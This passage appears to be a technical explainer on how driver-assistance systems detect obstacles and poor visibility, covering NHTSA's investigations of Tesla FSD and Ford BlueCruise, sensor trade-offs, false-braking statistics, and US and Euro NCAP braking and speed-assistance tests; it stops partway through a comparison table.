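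In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and any safety studies. Electrek describes the change as softening the alert that tells drivers the system can't see. The change is hard to defend because a driver watching the road would hear a chime but might miss a yellow message on the screen.

NHTSA has also asked Tesla for the emails, tests and technical records related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla handed over during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only sensing. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) suggests that Tesla may long have known of the risk of removing radar. The document's title fits that reading, but its contents are not public, and it could be anything from a safety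 warning to a list of cases in which the old radar had helped.

NHTSA also asked Tesla whether some of its public statements are accurate. One was a reply by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to a post saying that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another statement, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes these statements has less reason to take over when visibility is poor.

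Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes. No recall or closure had followed by 5 December 2026, so EA26002 appears to still be open.

### How software can notice that it cannot see

The simplest methods use measurements of the image, such as the number of saturated pixels or the sharpness of edges. Dirt is fairly easy to detect when the car is moving, because it stays in the same place in the image while the scenery moves past. Fog is harder to detect, because a pale image with few edges might also show an empty road under a dull sky.

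Developers can also train a classifier on images that people have labelled as showing fog, dust or glare. The classifier gives each image a score, and the software warns the driver when the score passes a threshold. Tesla's system seems to work this way. In its letter, NHTSA names two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks for the training images, the thresholds and the numbers of correct and missed detections for each.

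Choosing the threshold is difficult because cameras work properly nearly all the time. Suppose a camera is impaired for 100 minutes out of every 100,000, and a classifier catches 95% of the impaired minutes but raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. It will give 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones. Drivers who hear about ten false warnings for each correct one will soon ignore them, so engineers have a good reason to raise the threshold or make the alert quieter. Either choice makes a crash without an effective warning more likely. This may be why Tesla toned down its alert in 2024, although it has not said so publicly. NHTSA has asked how much Tesla increased missed detections when it reduced false braking in poor visibility.

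Even correctly detecting an obscured view takes time. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise one, decide whether to stay on, alert the driver and disengage. At 110 km/h, the car travels 31 m during each second these steps take.

A less abrupt approach is to limit the car's speed so that it can always stop within the distance its cameras can see. The software could estimate that distance from the farthest lane markings it can detect. If they fade at 60 m on a wet road, the car should go no faster than about 72 km/h. It would then slow down gradually as fog thickened, without a single threshold between "fine" and "degraded".

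*NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article labelled as AI-written, reports that version 15 of Tesla's FSD, released in November 2026, improved speed control in bad weather. Its only evidence is an owner's account of driving in fog, which Musk endorsed, so the claim still needs to be confirmed.

A car with several kinds of sensor can also check them against each other. If the radar detects a vehicle 80 m ahead and the camera doesn't, there is reason to suspect the camera. A camera-only car can only compare its cameras with one another, and fog impairs them all. Adding other sensors doesn't provide this check automatically, so engineers have to build it separately. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of camera, lidar and radar faults, point out that software which combines sensors can mask the weakness of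 one without identifying which it is. The car then drives well enough until the remaining sensor fails too.

### What direct photon counting can and cannot recover

Tesla uses a technique it calls direct photon counting to deal with glare. In most cameras, an image processor turns the sensor's raw numbers into a picture that looks good to people. It may render everything above a certain brightness as plain white, even where the raw numbers still differ. On an earnings call in April 2025, Musk said that Tesla bypasses this processor and works from the raw numbers. According to NHTSA, Tesla claims the technique is a breakthrough that eliminates degraded camera performance in glare.

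Physics partly supports the claim that a network using raw sensor data can see through glare. Suppose a pixel collects 1,000 photons when it images the road and 700 when it images a dark car. The difference of 300 is about nine times the random fluctuation, which is √1,000, or about 32. If glare adds 9,000 photons to both counts, the contrast falls to a tenth of its original value and the picture looks washed out. But the difference is still 300, and the fluctuation has grown only to 100, so the signal is three times the noise. A network working from the raw data could plausibly find a car that a person looking at the processed picture would miss.

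"Eliminates" is too strong, because the signal in this example is still only a third as clear as it was. Raw numbers also don't help with a completely full pixel, which outputs its maximum whatever is in front of it.

Photon counting should help much less with fog, because fog removes light from the car's signal instead of adding light on top of it, as glare does. With 100 m visibility, the difference of 300 photons shrinks to about 33 at 74 m, while the fluctuation stays near 32. Pooling many pixels can still bring out a large vehicle, but reading the sensor differently doesn't restore the lost photons. Some of the crashes in NHTSA's investigation happened in fog or dust, so even if photon counting works as Tesla describes, it could leave part of the problem unsolved.

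Very little is known about which cars have it. In March 2026 NHTSA wrote that it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or to which vehicles. In its July letter, NHTSA asked which hardware and software versions have photon counting active, which others could use it, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash. Tesla had presented the technique to NHTSA a year earlier, but in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) it asked the agency to keep the marked material secret because competitors could benefit from it. The request does disclose that the presentation included data from low-visibility situations. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that another of Tesla's answers from that summer has no public version. Tesla may therefore have good measurements, but outsiders can't check them.

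### Are cameras enough?

People who argue for camera-only sensing usually start from the fact that humans drive by sight. Musk reportedly told Tesla's engineers that people manage with two eyes, so cars should manage with cameras. Human driving does show that light contains enough information to drive at a human standard, at least when a human brain processes it. A car also has cameras on every side and never gets tired.

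Human drivers also crash in fog and low sun, so matching them there is a low target. Unlike a fixed camera, a driver can lower the visor, put on sunglasses or move their head a few centimetres to get the sun behind the mirror. More importantly, people usually notice at once when they can't see, even if many then slow down too little. The argument from human sight assumes that the software also detects when visibility is poor, and NHTSA suspects a defect in that detection.

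Tesla also argues that more sensors cause conflicts. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to choose between them, and 试驾备忘录 reports Musk's view that this ambiguity is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor. The conflict is real. Suppose camera and radar each miss 1% of obstacles and each raise the occasional false alarm, independently of each other. A car that brakes when either detects something will have about twice as many false alarms as a car with one sensor. A car that brakes only when both detect something will have almost no false alarms, but it will miss about 2% of obstacles instead of 1%.

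However, when the sensors disagree, the car can also slow down and alert the driver while it gathers more data. A camera-only car gets no such warning when its cameras are wrong, and that doesn't make it safer. The argument against radar is stronger for the low-resolution radar Tesla removed than for radar in general. According to 快科技's summary of Electrek's reporting, Musk acknowledged in a private message that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but he said at the time that no suitable radar existed. Tesla later fitted its own high-resolution radar to some Model S and Model X cars, then gave it up on the grounds that it added more noise than useful signal, according to 试驾备忘录.

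Cost was once a good reason to leave out lidar, but it is becoming a weaker one. According to the same article, a lidar in China costs thousands of yuan, or hundreds of dollars, and cars costing about 100,000 yuan now carry one. Carmakers still have to pay for the extra wiring, computing and calibration.

The main argument for using several types of sensor is that they fail in different conditions. Possenti and colleagues describe cameras as highly sensitive to lighting and weather, and radar as largely immune to poor light and resilient in bad weather. Car radar waves are about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, and pass through fog almost undisturbed. Radar's faults include ghost objects caused by reflections, interference from other radars, and a weaker signal when water or dirt covers the sensor. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in darkness, but fog weakens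 its pulse on the way out and again on the way back. If 11% of the light gets through 74 m of fog, only about 1% completes the round trip. Lidar can partly compensate by timing the echoes, which separates light reflected by nearby droplets from light reflected by a car further away.

It is tempting to multiply the miss rates. If a camera misses one obstacle in 100 and a lidar misses one in 100, the pair would miss one in 10,000. But the correct formula is

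P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera has missed)

and the last term equals the lidar's ordinary miss rate only if the two failures are independent. Fog makes both more likely at once. Here are some invented miss rates, with 1% of obstacles appearing in thick fog:

| | Clear air | Thick fog | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.1% | 50% | 0.6% |
| Lidar | 0.1% | 50% | 0.6% |
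| Radar | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Camera and lidar both miss | 0.0001% | 25% | 1 in 400 |
| Camera and radar both miss | 0.002% | 1% | 1 in 8,300 |

Multiplying the overall rates for camera and lidar would give one miss in 28,000, about 70 times too optimistic. The radar in this example is a worse sensor than the lidar overall, but it complements the camera much better because fog doesn't affect it. Similarly, a second forward-facing camera helps when dirt covers the first but adds almost nothing in fog.

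Few measurements compare sensors on the same obstacle. The deer study in which thermal cameras outperformed ordinary ones tested recognition in images, not whole cars. In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober drove a Tesla Model Y and a car with lidar towards a child-sized dummy in artificial fog. The Tesla hit the dummy and the car with lidar stopped. This fairly illustrates what lidar can do at short range, but it was a demonstration with very few runs, and the Tesla was using Autopilot, the company's simpler Level 2 system, not FSD.

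NHTSA has asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. With those figures, anyone could compare FSD's detection range in each condition with the car's stopping distance.

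## Obstacles sensed but not braked for, and braking for nothing

A longer detection range only helps if the car brakes for what it detects. Sometimes a radar echo or a weak response in the network indicates that something is in the road, but the car brakes too late or not at all because the software gives that evidence too little weight, loses track of the object or places it in another lane. Engineers can make a car respond to weaker evidence, but it will then also brake more often for shadows and bridges.

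### Time to collision and the braking threshold

Time to collision (TTC) is the time a car would take to reach an obstacle if neither changed speed:

TTC = d / v

where d is the distance and v the closing speed. A car doing 110 km/h has a TTC of 2.4 seconds when it is 74 m from a parked van. A simple emergency-braking rule sets two thresholds. The car brakes when TTC falls below a certain time and the software's confidence that the obstacle is real exceeds a certain level.

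One time limit doesn't suit every speed. If the brakes take t seconds to act, stopping short of a stationary obstacle requires a deceleration of

a = v / (2 × (TTC − t))

With a delay of half a second, a car that reacts at a time to collision (TTC) of 2 seconds must brake at 4.6 m/s² at 50 km/h, which is fairly firm. At 110 km/h it must brake at 10.2 m/s², more than the 8 m/s² assumed here for hard braking on a dry road. Reacting earlier leads to more unnecessary braking, because many situations with a short TTC resolve themselves. For example, a car ahead that slows to turn off the road may be two seconds away but leave the road before the following car reaches it.

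*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses similar calculations to express both kinds of error in terms of braking. It rates a missed object by the peak braking needed to avoid it, and a false detection by the speed the car needlessly loses. This separates serious errors from trivial ones. At 110 km/h, a car that responds to the van at 150 m needs to brake at only 3.5 m/s², so it can easily make up the delay if it loses the van for a few frames at that range. If it responds at 50 m, it needs 13.5 m/s², which ordinary tyres can't deliver.

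### How a sensed obstacle fails to trigger the brakes

Low confidence in a detection is the most direct reason a system fails to brake for an obstacle it has sensed. Ford's system requires more evidence to brake than to issue a warning, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Radar alone can trigger a warning about a moving object, but automatic emergency braking needs high confidence from camera and radar combined. If the radar detects an unlit car at night and the camera doesn't, confidence may never get high enough for the system to brake.

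The software can also drop an object between frames. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a vehicle ahead that vanished from the software's data for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late, a delay in which a car at 110 km/h travels 18 m. The simulated car crashed in 27.3% of runs where it was following another vehicle on a highway. In stop-and-go traffic it crashed less often, but it came within a metre of the vehicle ahead in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally. The attack targeted lidar, but any software that needs several detections before it responds to a new object could have the same problem.

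Software that wrongly predicts the car's path can assign a correctly detected obstacle to the wrong lane. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, the car's lane 74 m ahead is about 5.5 m to the side of a straight line from the car. That is more than a lane's width, so software that misjudges the bend may place a stopped car in its own lane in the next one and drive on. The opposite mistake makes the car brake for a vehicle it would have passed safely.

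Software may also detect an object but class it as harmless, as it may have done with the log that a Tesla drove over. Many systems ignore whole groups of stationary objects at high speed. Ordinary car radar measures closing speed well but height poorly, so a bridge 150 m ahead can produce nearly the same signal as a stopped lorry. A car at 110 km/h that passes under a bridge or sign gantry every 2 km meets 55 of them an hour. If the software mistakes one in a thousand for a stopped vehicle, the car brakes for nothing about every 18 hours. Stopped vehicles in a motorway lane are much rarer than bridges, which gives designers a reason to filter out both.

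Finally, emergency braking may not work at the speed the car is travelling. Ford's AEB responds to vehicles at any speed the car can reach, but to pedestrians and cyclists only up to 50 mph (80 km/h). Most motorway traffic is faster than that, so the system would not brake for someone standing beside a broken-down car, even if the sensors detected them.

### One false alarm in ten million

Emergency braking has to be right almost every time because the software makes so many decisions. If it decides ten times a second whether to brake, and brakes wrongly once in ten million decisions, the car brakes for nothing about once every 278 hours of driving. For someone who drives an hour a day, that is about once every nine months. A million such drivers would have about 3,600 false brakings a day in total.

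Some real obstacles score no higher than some harmless scenes, so a lower confidence threshold catches more obstacles but also causes more false braking. The table shows what happens in an invented example in which the scores of empty roads and of real obstacles form two bell curves, 6.5 standard deviations apart:

| Wrong decisions to brake | Time between false brakings | Obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|
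| 1 in 10 million | 278 hours | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 28 hours | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.3% |

In this example, cutting the misses from 10% to 1.3% makes false braking a hundred times as frequent. Only a better detector, which moves the two curves further apart, can reduce both errors at once. The times in the table are calculated as if every wrong decision were a separate event. A shadow misclassified as an obstacle for one second produces ten wrong decisions but only one false braking, so the real intervals between false brakings would be longer.

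Frequent false alarms give manufacturers a reason to raise the threshold for braking, as they do for warnings about impaired cameras. Drivers might switch off a system that brakes for nothing every month, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash.

### Teslas and Hondas that braked for nothing

When NHTSA opened an investigation into false braking by Teslas on 16 February 2022, it had received 354 complaints in nine months about Model 3 and Model Y cars of the 2021 and 2022 model years. It estimated that 416,000 cars were affected. By the time it closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, the number of cars had grown to 695,000 and reported incidents to about 25,900, mostly from Tesla's records. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing document, lists no crashes or injuries.

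In a typical complaint, the car was on a fast road with nothing ahead of it when it lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely. The braking came from adaptive cruise control, Autopilot or FSD. NHTSA treats it as separate from AEB, which sounds a warning when it acts.

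NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. This fits the complaints about shadows, which radar would not detect. The timing is weaker evidence than a comparison of similar cars with and without radar, because Tesla was also changing the rest of its software.

Tesla released updates in February and March 2022 that addressed the unexpected braking. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates may well explain much of the fall, but publicity also affects how many people complain. NHTSA noted that complaints had risen around news coverage and the opening of its investigation. The agency closed the case without requiring any action from Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists. It did not report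 in the closing document whether the updates made the cars miss more real obstacles, as a higher threshold would.

A rough calculation helps explain why so many incidents caused no crashes. If the driver behind brakes just as hard but 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by 1.5 seconds. For a loss of 15 mph (24 km/h), that is about 10 m. A driver following 1.5 seconds behind at 110 km/h has a gap of 46 m, which would close entirely if the car in front braked to a stop.

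Hondas had a similar problem but braked harder. In February 2022, NHTSA also began investigating about 1.7 million Accords and CR-Vs whose AEB allegedly activated with nothing in the way. It extended the investigation to about three million cars in 2024, by which time it had reports of dozens of crashes. The cars first investigated have radar as well as a camera, so radar evidently doesn't prevent all false braking, though it may prevent some caused by shadows.

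### Ford BlueCruise and stationary cars

BlueCruise is Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary cars at night and killed three people. Each had a forward camera and five radars, including a forward-facing mid-range unit.

In San Antonio on 24 February, a Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h) hit a Honda CR-V standing in the centre lane. In Philadelphia on 3 March, another Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The speed limit there was 45 mph because of roadworks. In both crashes, neither the car nor its driver braked or steered away.

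The Philadelphia car recorded what its software had registered during the last two seconds, which is unusually good evidence for a failure of this kind:

| Time before impact | Vehicle ahead, according to the software |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | Moving vehicle, 71 m away |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None |
| 0.4 s | Stationary vehicle, 15 m away, confidence 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 s | Stationary vehicle, 8 m away, confidence 0 out of 5 |

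The moving vehicle was probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. AEB requires a confidence of 5, so it did not brake for the Elantra. The NTSB thinks the late detection came from the radar, because the camera system registered no threat. The software requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

The Elantra therefore counts as sensed but not braked for, although the delay before the software selected it mattered more than the failure to brake. Full braking from 0.4 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed by only about 7 mph. The recording covers only the vehicle the software had selected as the one ahead, so it can't show whether the radar had picked up the Elantra earlier and the software had discarded the echo.

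Cruise control would not have helped even with an early detection. According to the NTSB, Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never registered as moving, when the car is travelling above 65 mph. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the cutoff at 62 mph. Ford explained that false detections are more likely at long range and that sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual doesn't mention the cutoff, so a driver who has seen the car slow for a stationary queue at 60 mph has no way of knowing that it won't do so at 70.

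Above the cutoff, AEB is the only automatic function that can still brake for a stopped car. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current AEB systems using cameras and radar to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. BlueCruise nevertheless allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, day or night. Ford could reasonably defend either the cautious braking or the high speed alone, but together they leave the driver as the only protection against a stopped car.

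NHTSA opened its own investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis of about 129,000 Mach-Es. It found four more frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects, two of them involving other Ford models with a hands-on version of the system. It also found a pattern of non-crash reports in which drivers had to brake hard, or AEB activated, because cruise control had not slowed for a vehicle ahead. In June 2025 it sent Ford further questions in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025).

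These crashes show that a second type of sensor can't prevent a crash if the software discards its detections whenever the camera doesn't confirm them. They don't show that radar is useless, and nobody has tested a camera-only car in the same two situations.

### Does emergency braking need to know what the object is?

If the camera's failure to recognise a car can override the radar, one remedy is to give the camera a simpler task. *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which the radar finds an object and the camera only checks that something is there. The software projects the radar's position onto the image, cuts out a small patch and counts the pixels that lie on an edge, where brightness changes sharply. If edges make up at least 2.5% of the patch, it accepts the object as real. This needs no neural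 network or training images and takes about 0.12 milliseconds per patch.

The researchers fitted the system to a golf cart and drove it at 20–30 km/h towards boxes, bicycles and pedestrians. It braked in all 33 staged situations that required braking, but also in all three that did not.

Recall alone proves little because it counts only the cases where braking was right, so a cart that braked for everything would also score 100%. Three trials are too few to measure the false-alarm rate, which could be as low as about 30%. Even with 33 successes out of 33, the cart could still miss up to about 9% of such obstacles. On ordinary drives, the cart braked in 29 of 33 sessions, and a manual review found a real obstacle in its path each time. This is more encouraging, but a session with one justified braking is little evidence of how the cart would behave over hundreds of hours.

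The camera check often accepted patches that contained no obstacle. In a sample of 317 patches labelled by one of the researchers, it accepted 158 of the 159 with an obstacle and 80 of the 158 without one. In the evening, when street lights and reflections added edges, only about 27% of the patches it accepted contained an obstacle. Raising the edge threshold from 2.5% to 8% cut wrong acceptances from 80 to 24 but increased missed obstacles from 1 to 29.

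Akula and colleagues expect a higher threshold to reduce false braking substantially. It might not help in the three staged cases, because most of those objects were real and stood beside the cart's path, and a bicycle beside the path has as many edges as one in the middle of it. The published braking rule also does little to screen out such objects. Under this rule, the system brakes for an accepted object 3 to 25 m away if the TTC is under 3.5 seconds, and at 30 km/h every stationary object within 25 m meets the TTC condition.

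The study therefore supports the limited conclusion that software can brake for an object without identifying it as a box or a bicycle, provided the radar has detected it and it is in the car's path. The software still has to determine whether the object is in that path, and it must classify the object at least roughly to avoid braking for a plastic bag or to predict that a child will keep running. A system tuned to brake for almost everything within 25 m also can't be used unchanged on a motorway, where the car has to respond at 74 m or more.

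### From a network's error rate to the risk of a crash

Engineers often use a fault tree to relate a detector's miss rate to the car's crash rate, because a car whose detector misses 10% of obstacles in single images will not necessarily hit 10% of obstacles. They start with the event they want to prevent, such as hitting a stopped car, and work backwards through its causes. The crash happens only if both the system and the driver fail to brake, so engineers multiply those probabilities if the two failures are independent. The system fails if perception, planning or the brakes fail, so they add those probabilities if they are small. They can then work down the tree to set a maximum failure rate for each part.

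Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an example from aviation, a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The fault tree allows it to miss a sign in at most one taxi operation in 5,000. The software examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six, so it fails if it misses the sign in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in each image, the probability of failure is

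P = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1 this gives about one failure in 20,000, comfortably within the target. A network that misses the sign in every tenth image therefore seems good enough.

This result depends on the misses being independent, and Pai acknowledges that they aren't, because consecutive images look much alike. In the worst case, a network that misses a sign once misses it in all 12 images. The system then fails one time in ten, which is 500 times the allowed rate. The Tesla that failed to slow for the same fallen tree four times shows how persistent such errors can be. Pai argues that the formula only sets the requirement, and that engineers must then test the system on realistic image sequences. That is reasonable, but it means a good score on single images can't establish that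 the system is safe. The example also leaves out false alarms, which Pai plans to add.

Researchers can also create errors on purpose and count the resulting crashes, a method called error injection. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights. In about half of them, they altered the perception system's list of vehicles before the controller used it. Hiding a vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and adding a nonexistent one multiplied them by 2.2. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, while one of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect.

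The effect depended heavily on which vehicle the error affected. Hiding or faking the first vehicle to cross raised the odds of a collision sixfold, while doing the same with the third cut them to about a quarter of normal. Predicting crashes therefore requires knowing where the errors occur, not just their average rate. Errors with a probability of 1% or 5% had no statistically significant effect on collisions, but at 5% the data are still consistent with an increase of about half.

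Compared with the error-free runs, setting the error probability to 1% reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle by 1.62 m, slightly more than setting it to 25% did. A 1% error probability should hardly change the average, so switching on the injection software may itself have changed how the simulated car drove. If so, comparisons with the error-free runs are probably less reliable than comparisons between types of error.

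Both methods are easiest to apply to a modular system. Nascimento and colleagues used a simple rule-based controller partly because its behaviour is easier to interpret than a black-box model's. An end-to-end network may have no list of vehicles to delete the van from, but an engineer can erase the van from the camera images instead and check whether the braking changes. This test shows whether the van influenced the output, but not why its influence was too small.

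*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a separate monitor that tries to predict when an end-to-end network with an internal perception stage is about to cause a collision, and sorted the collisions by cause. Collisions were harder to predict without raising more false alarms when the network had missed the object, although the monitor still caught some of them. A monitor that relies on the network's own perception misses some of the same objects, and it also needs an alarm threshold.

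## What track tests, road tests and approval rules cover

Driver-assistance systems also need tests that don't depend on their own perception. Regulators and consumer groups test braking on closed tracks and speed-limit recognition on public roads. None of the American or European tests described below puts an animal or debris in the car's path or has it drive through fog or towards a low sun, so a car can pass them all and still fail in these situations.

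### American braking tests

FMVSS 127 is the US federal standard for AEB on cars and light trucks. NHTSA issued it in 2024 and gave most carmakers until September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, sued in January 2025 to overturn it. In the US, carmakers certify their own cars and NHTSA buys a sample to check, so a model can go on sale without an official test.

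In track tests, the car approaches a stopped, slower or braking vehicle. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) must prevent contact without driver input at up to 80 km/h. At up to 100 km/h, it must prevent contact when the brake pedal is also pressed, simulating a driver who reacts but brakes too gently. In other tests, adult and child dummies cross the road or stand in it, in daylight and in darkness, while the car travels at up to about 65 km/h. Any contact, even at low speed, is a failure.

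Two more tests check for false braking. In one, the car drives between two parked cars, and in the other it drives over a steel plate flat on the road. It must not brake hard in either. The plate is the closest thing to debris in the standard, and the car passes that test by driving over it.

These tests can reveal that the software did not recognise an object, or that it sensed the object but did not brake, but a collision with the dummy doesn't show which failure occurred. NHTSA tests in clear air and avoids driving towards a low sun, so its tests can't reveal a camera blinded by weather or glare. The two fatal BlueCruise crashes happened at 116–120 km/h, above the speeds at which a car has to avoid contact.

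In May 2026 the Tesla Model Y passed the driver-assistance tests in NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, a consumer rating separate from the legal standards. The newest tests are pass-or-fail and cover pedestrian braking, lane keeping and blind-spot assistance. Of these, only the pedestrian braking test is relevant to obstacle detection. It uses dummies by day and by night, at speeds up to about 60 km/h. Because the Model Y is camera-only, its pass is fair evidence that cameras can be enough to brake for a pedestrian in clear air, even in the dark, although the tests assess AEB and not FSD.

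### European braking tests

Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates new cars for safety, tests more situations and goes to higher speeds. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes these:

| What the car approaches | Speed of the tested car |
|---|---|
| Stationary car or motorcycle | 10–80 km/h |
| Car driving 10–60 km/h slower | 30–130 km/h |
| Car or motorcycle that starts to brake | 30–130 km/h |
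| Adult crossing, by day and by night | 10–60 km/h |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars, by day and by night | 10–60 km/h |
| Cyclist crossing | 10–60 km/h |
| Oncoming car or motorcycle, while the tested car turns across its path | 10–25 km/h |

Most of these tests give partial marks for hitting the target at a reduced speed. A car that approaches a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h gets full marks for stopping in time, three quarters for hitting it at up to 10 km/h, half for up to 20 km/h and a quarter for up to 30 km/h. This makes sense because slower impacts injure people less, but a car with a good score may have hit several of the targets.

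At 60 km/h and above, a carmaker can choose to have the collision warning tested instead of AEB when the car approaches a stationary vehicle. A robot waits 1.2 seconds after the warning, then brakes at about 4 m/s². At 80 km/h, the car travels about 27 m during the delay and 62 m while braking, so the warning has to come roughly four seconds before the car would otherwise hit the vehicle. Unlike the robot, a distracted driver may not react to every warning.

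The carmaker predicts the result for every combination of speed and position. In each scenario, Euro NCAP checks three to five of the standard combinations, chosen at random, plus two harder ones. If a fifth of the carmaker's predictions for one scenario were wrong, three random checks would find no errors about half the time. But there are more than twenty scenarios, and a carmaker that overstated its results in all of them would almost certainly fail some checks.

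Euro NCAP requires a dry track with visibility above 1 km. It also forbids bridges, gantries and overhead signs above the test area because they can disturb the sensors. On motorways, these structures lead designers to filter out stationary radar echoes. A system that brakes correctly on the track could therefore brake unnecessarily too often on the road. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h from a speed of 40 km/h or above, the manufacturer must submit evidence that the car rarely brakes without cause.

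### Fog, glare and objects on the road

Euro NCAP awards points for coping with rain, fog, dirty sensors and a low sun, but it doesn't recreate these conditions in its own tests. The carmaker submits data from real driving to show that the function can still detect and classify objects. This is much easier than showing that the car can stop from a given speed. For example, a system that detects cars in fog at 40 m could meet the detection requirement but couldn't stop in time at 110 km/h.

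A maker that submitted nothing on sun glare would lose only 1.25% of the points for braking behind a stationary car. Robustness makes up a tenth of that score, and glare is one of eight equally weighted items within robustness.

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) allows laboratories to create glare only with headlights. At night, a stationary oncoming car in the next lane has its headlights dipped while a pedestrian crosses in front of it. The hazard is realistic, but street lights are on, and dipped headlights are far dimmer than the sun.

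The same document includes rubbish bins, electrical cabinets, lamp posts and bollards, but only as background objects among which the car has to pick out a pedestrian or cyclist. They stand beside the car's path, more than two metres from its centre line. Another rating document, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), has an entry for "items on road". It gives a car a fraction of a point for exchanging warning messages about such items over a network, and testers do not place one in front of the car.

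These gaps have practical causes. Laboratories in different countries have to get the same result, so the dummies follow international standards. Outdoor fog is hard to keep constant between runs. Dongchedi's boar test drew complaints about reproducibility. But a wooden beam of fixed height lying across the lane would be at least as easy to reproduce as a child dummy stepping out from between parked cars, and it would test a failure that no current protocol covers.

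### Cruise control and the assisted-driving grade

AEB is meant to act at the last moment, so separate tests check whether adaptive cruise control slows the car in good time. Only braking of up to 5 m/s² counts, so hard braking by AEB can't improve a poor result. In Euro NCAP's draft *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2024), the car approaches a stationary car at 60–130 km/h, on a straight and on a bend. At 130 km/h, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 148 m to stop.

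If the final tests keep those speeds, they would expose a stationary-vehicle cutoff like Ford's, at 100–105 km/h. The draft also includes a test in which the lead vehicle changes lane three seconds before it would reach a stationary car. This resembles the Philadelphia crash, but the tested car travels at only 70 or 90 km/h.

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) covers the complete Level 2 system and produces a grade separate from the car's stars. It scores how much the car assists and how well it keeps the driver involved, each out of 100. If the assistance score is higher, only the driver engagement score counts, so a system with 90 for assistance and 60 for driver engagement gets 60. Backup functions can add up to 100 points, and the best grade requires 160 of the 200. The idea behind this rule of counting the lower score is sound, because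 a capable system that lets its driver stop paying attention can be more dangerous than a less capable one that keeps the driver involved.

This grade also includes 2.5 points for a car that makes a sound or vibrates when bad conditions or a blocked sensor cause the system to reduce its assistance. An alert like Tesla's "FSD Degraded", which lost its chime in 2024, would presumably not earn them. The points cover only how the car announces a change it has already made. Testers do not obstruct the cameras' view to check whether the software detects the problem.

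### How the limit on the screen is tested

EU law has required intelligent speed assistance on new car models since July 2022 and on all new cars since July 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out a two-step test. Testers first put up at least three numerical speed-limit signs that are missing from the car's map, so that the system can't pass on map data alone. The system must display each limit within two seconds of the car passing the sign. Testers then take the car on a long drive on public roads.

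Euro NCAP has its own road test. According to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), this is the first time the rating has checked speed-limit accuracy on real roads.

| | EU rule | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 400 km, or 300 km if the result has settled | At least 2,000 km in three to five countries |
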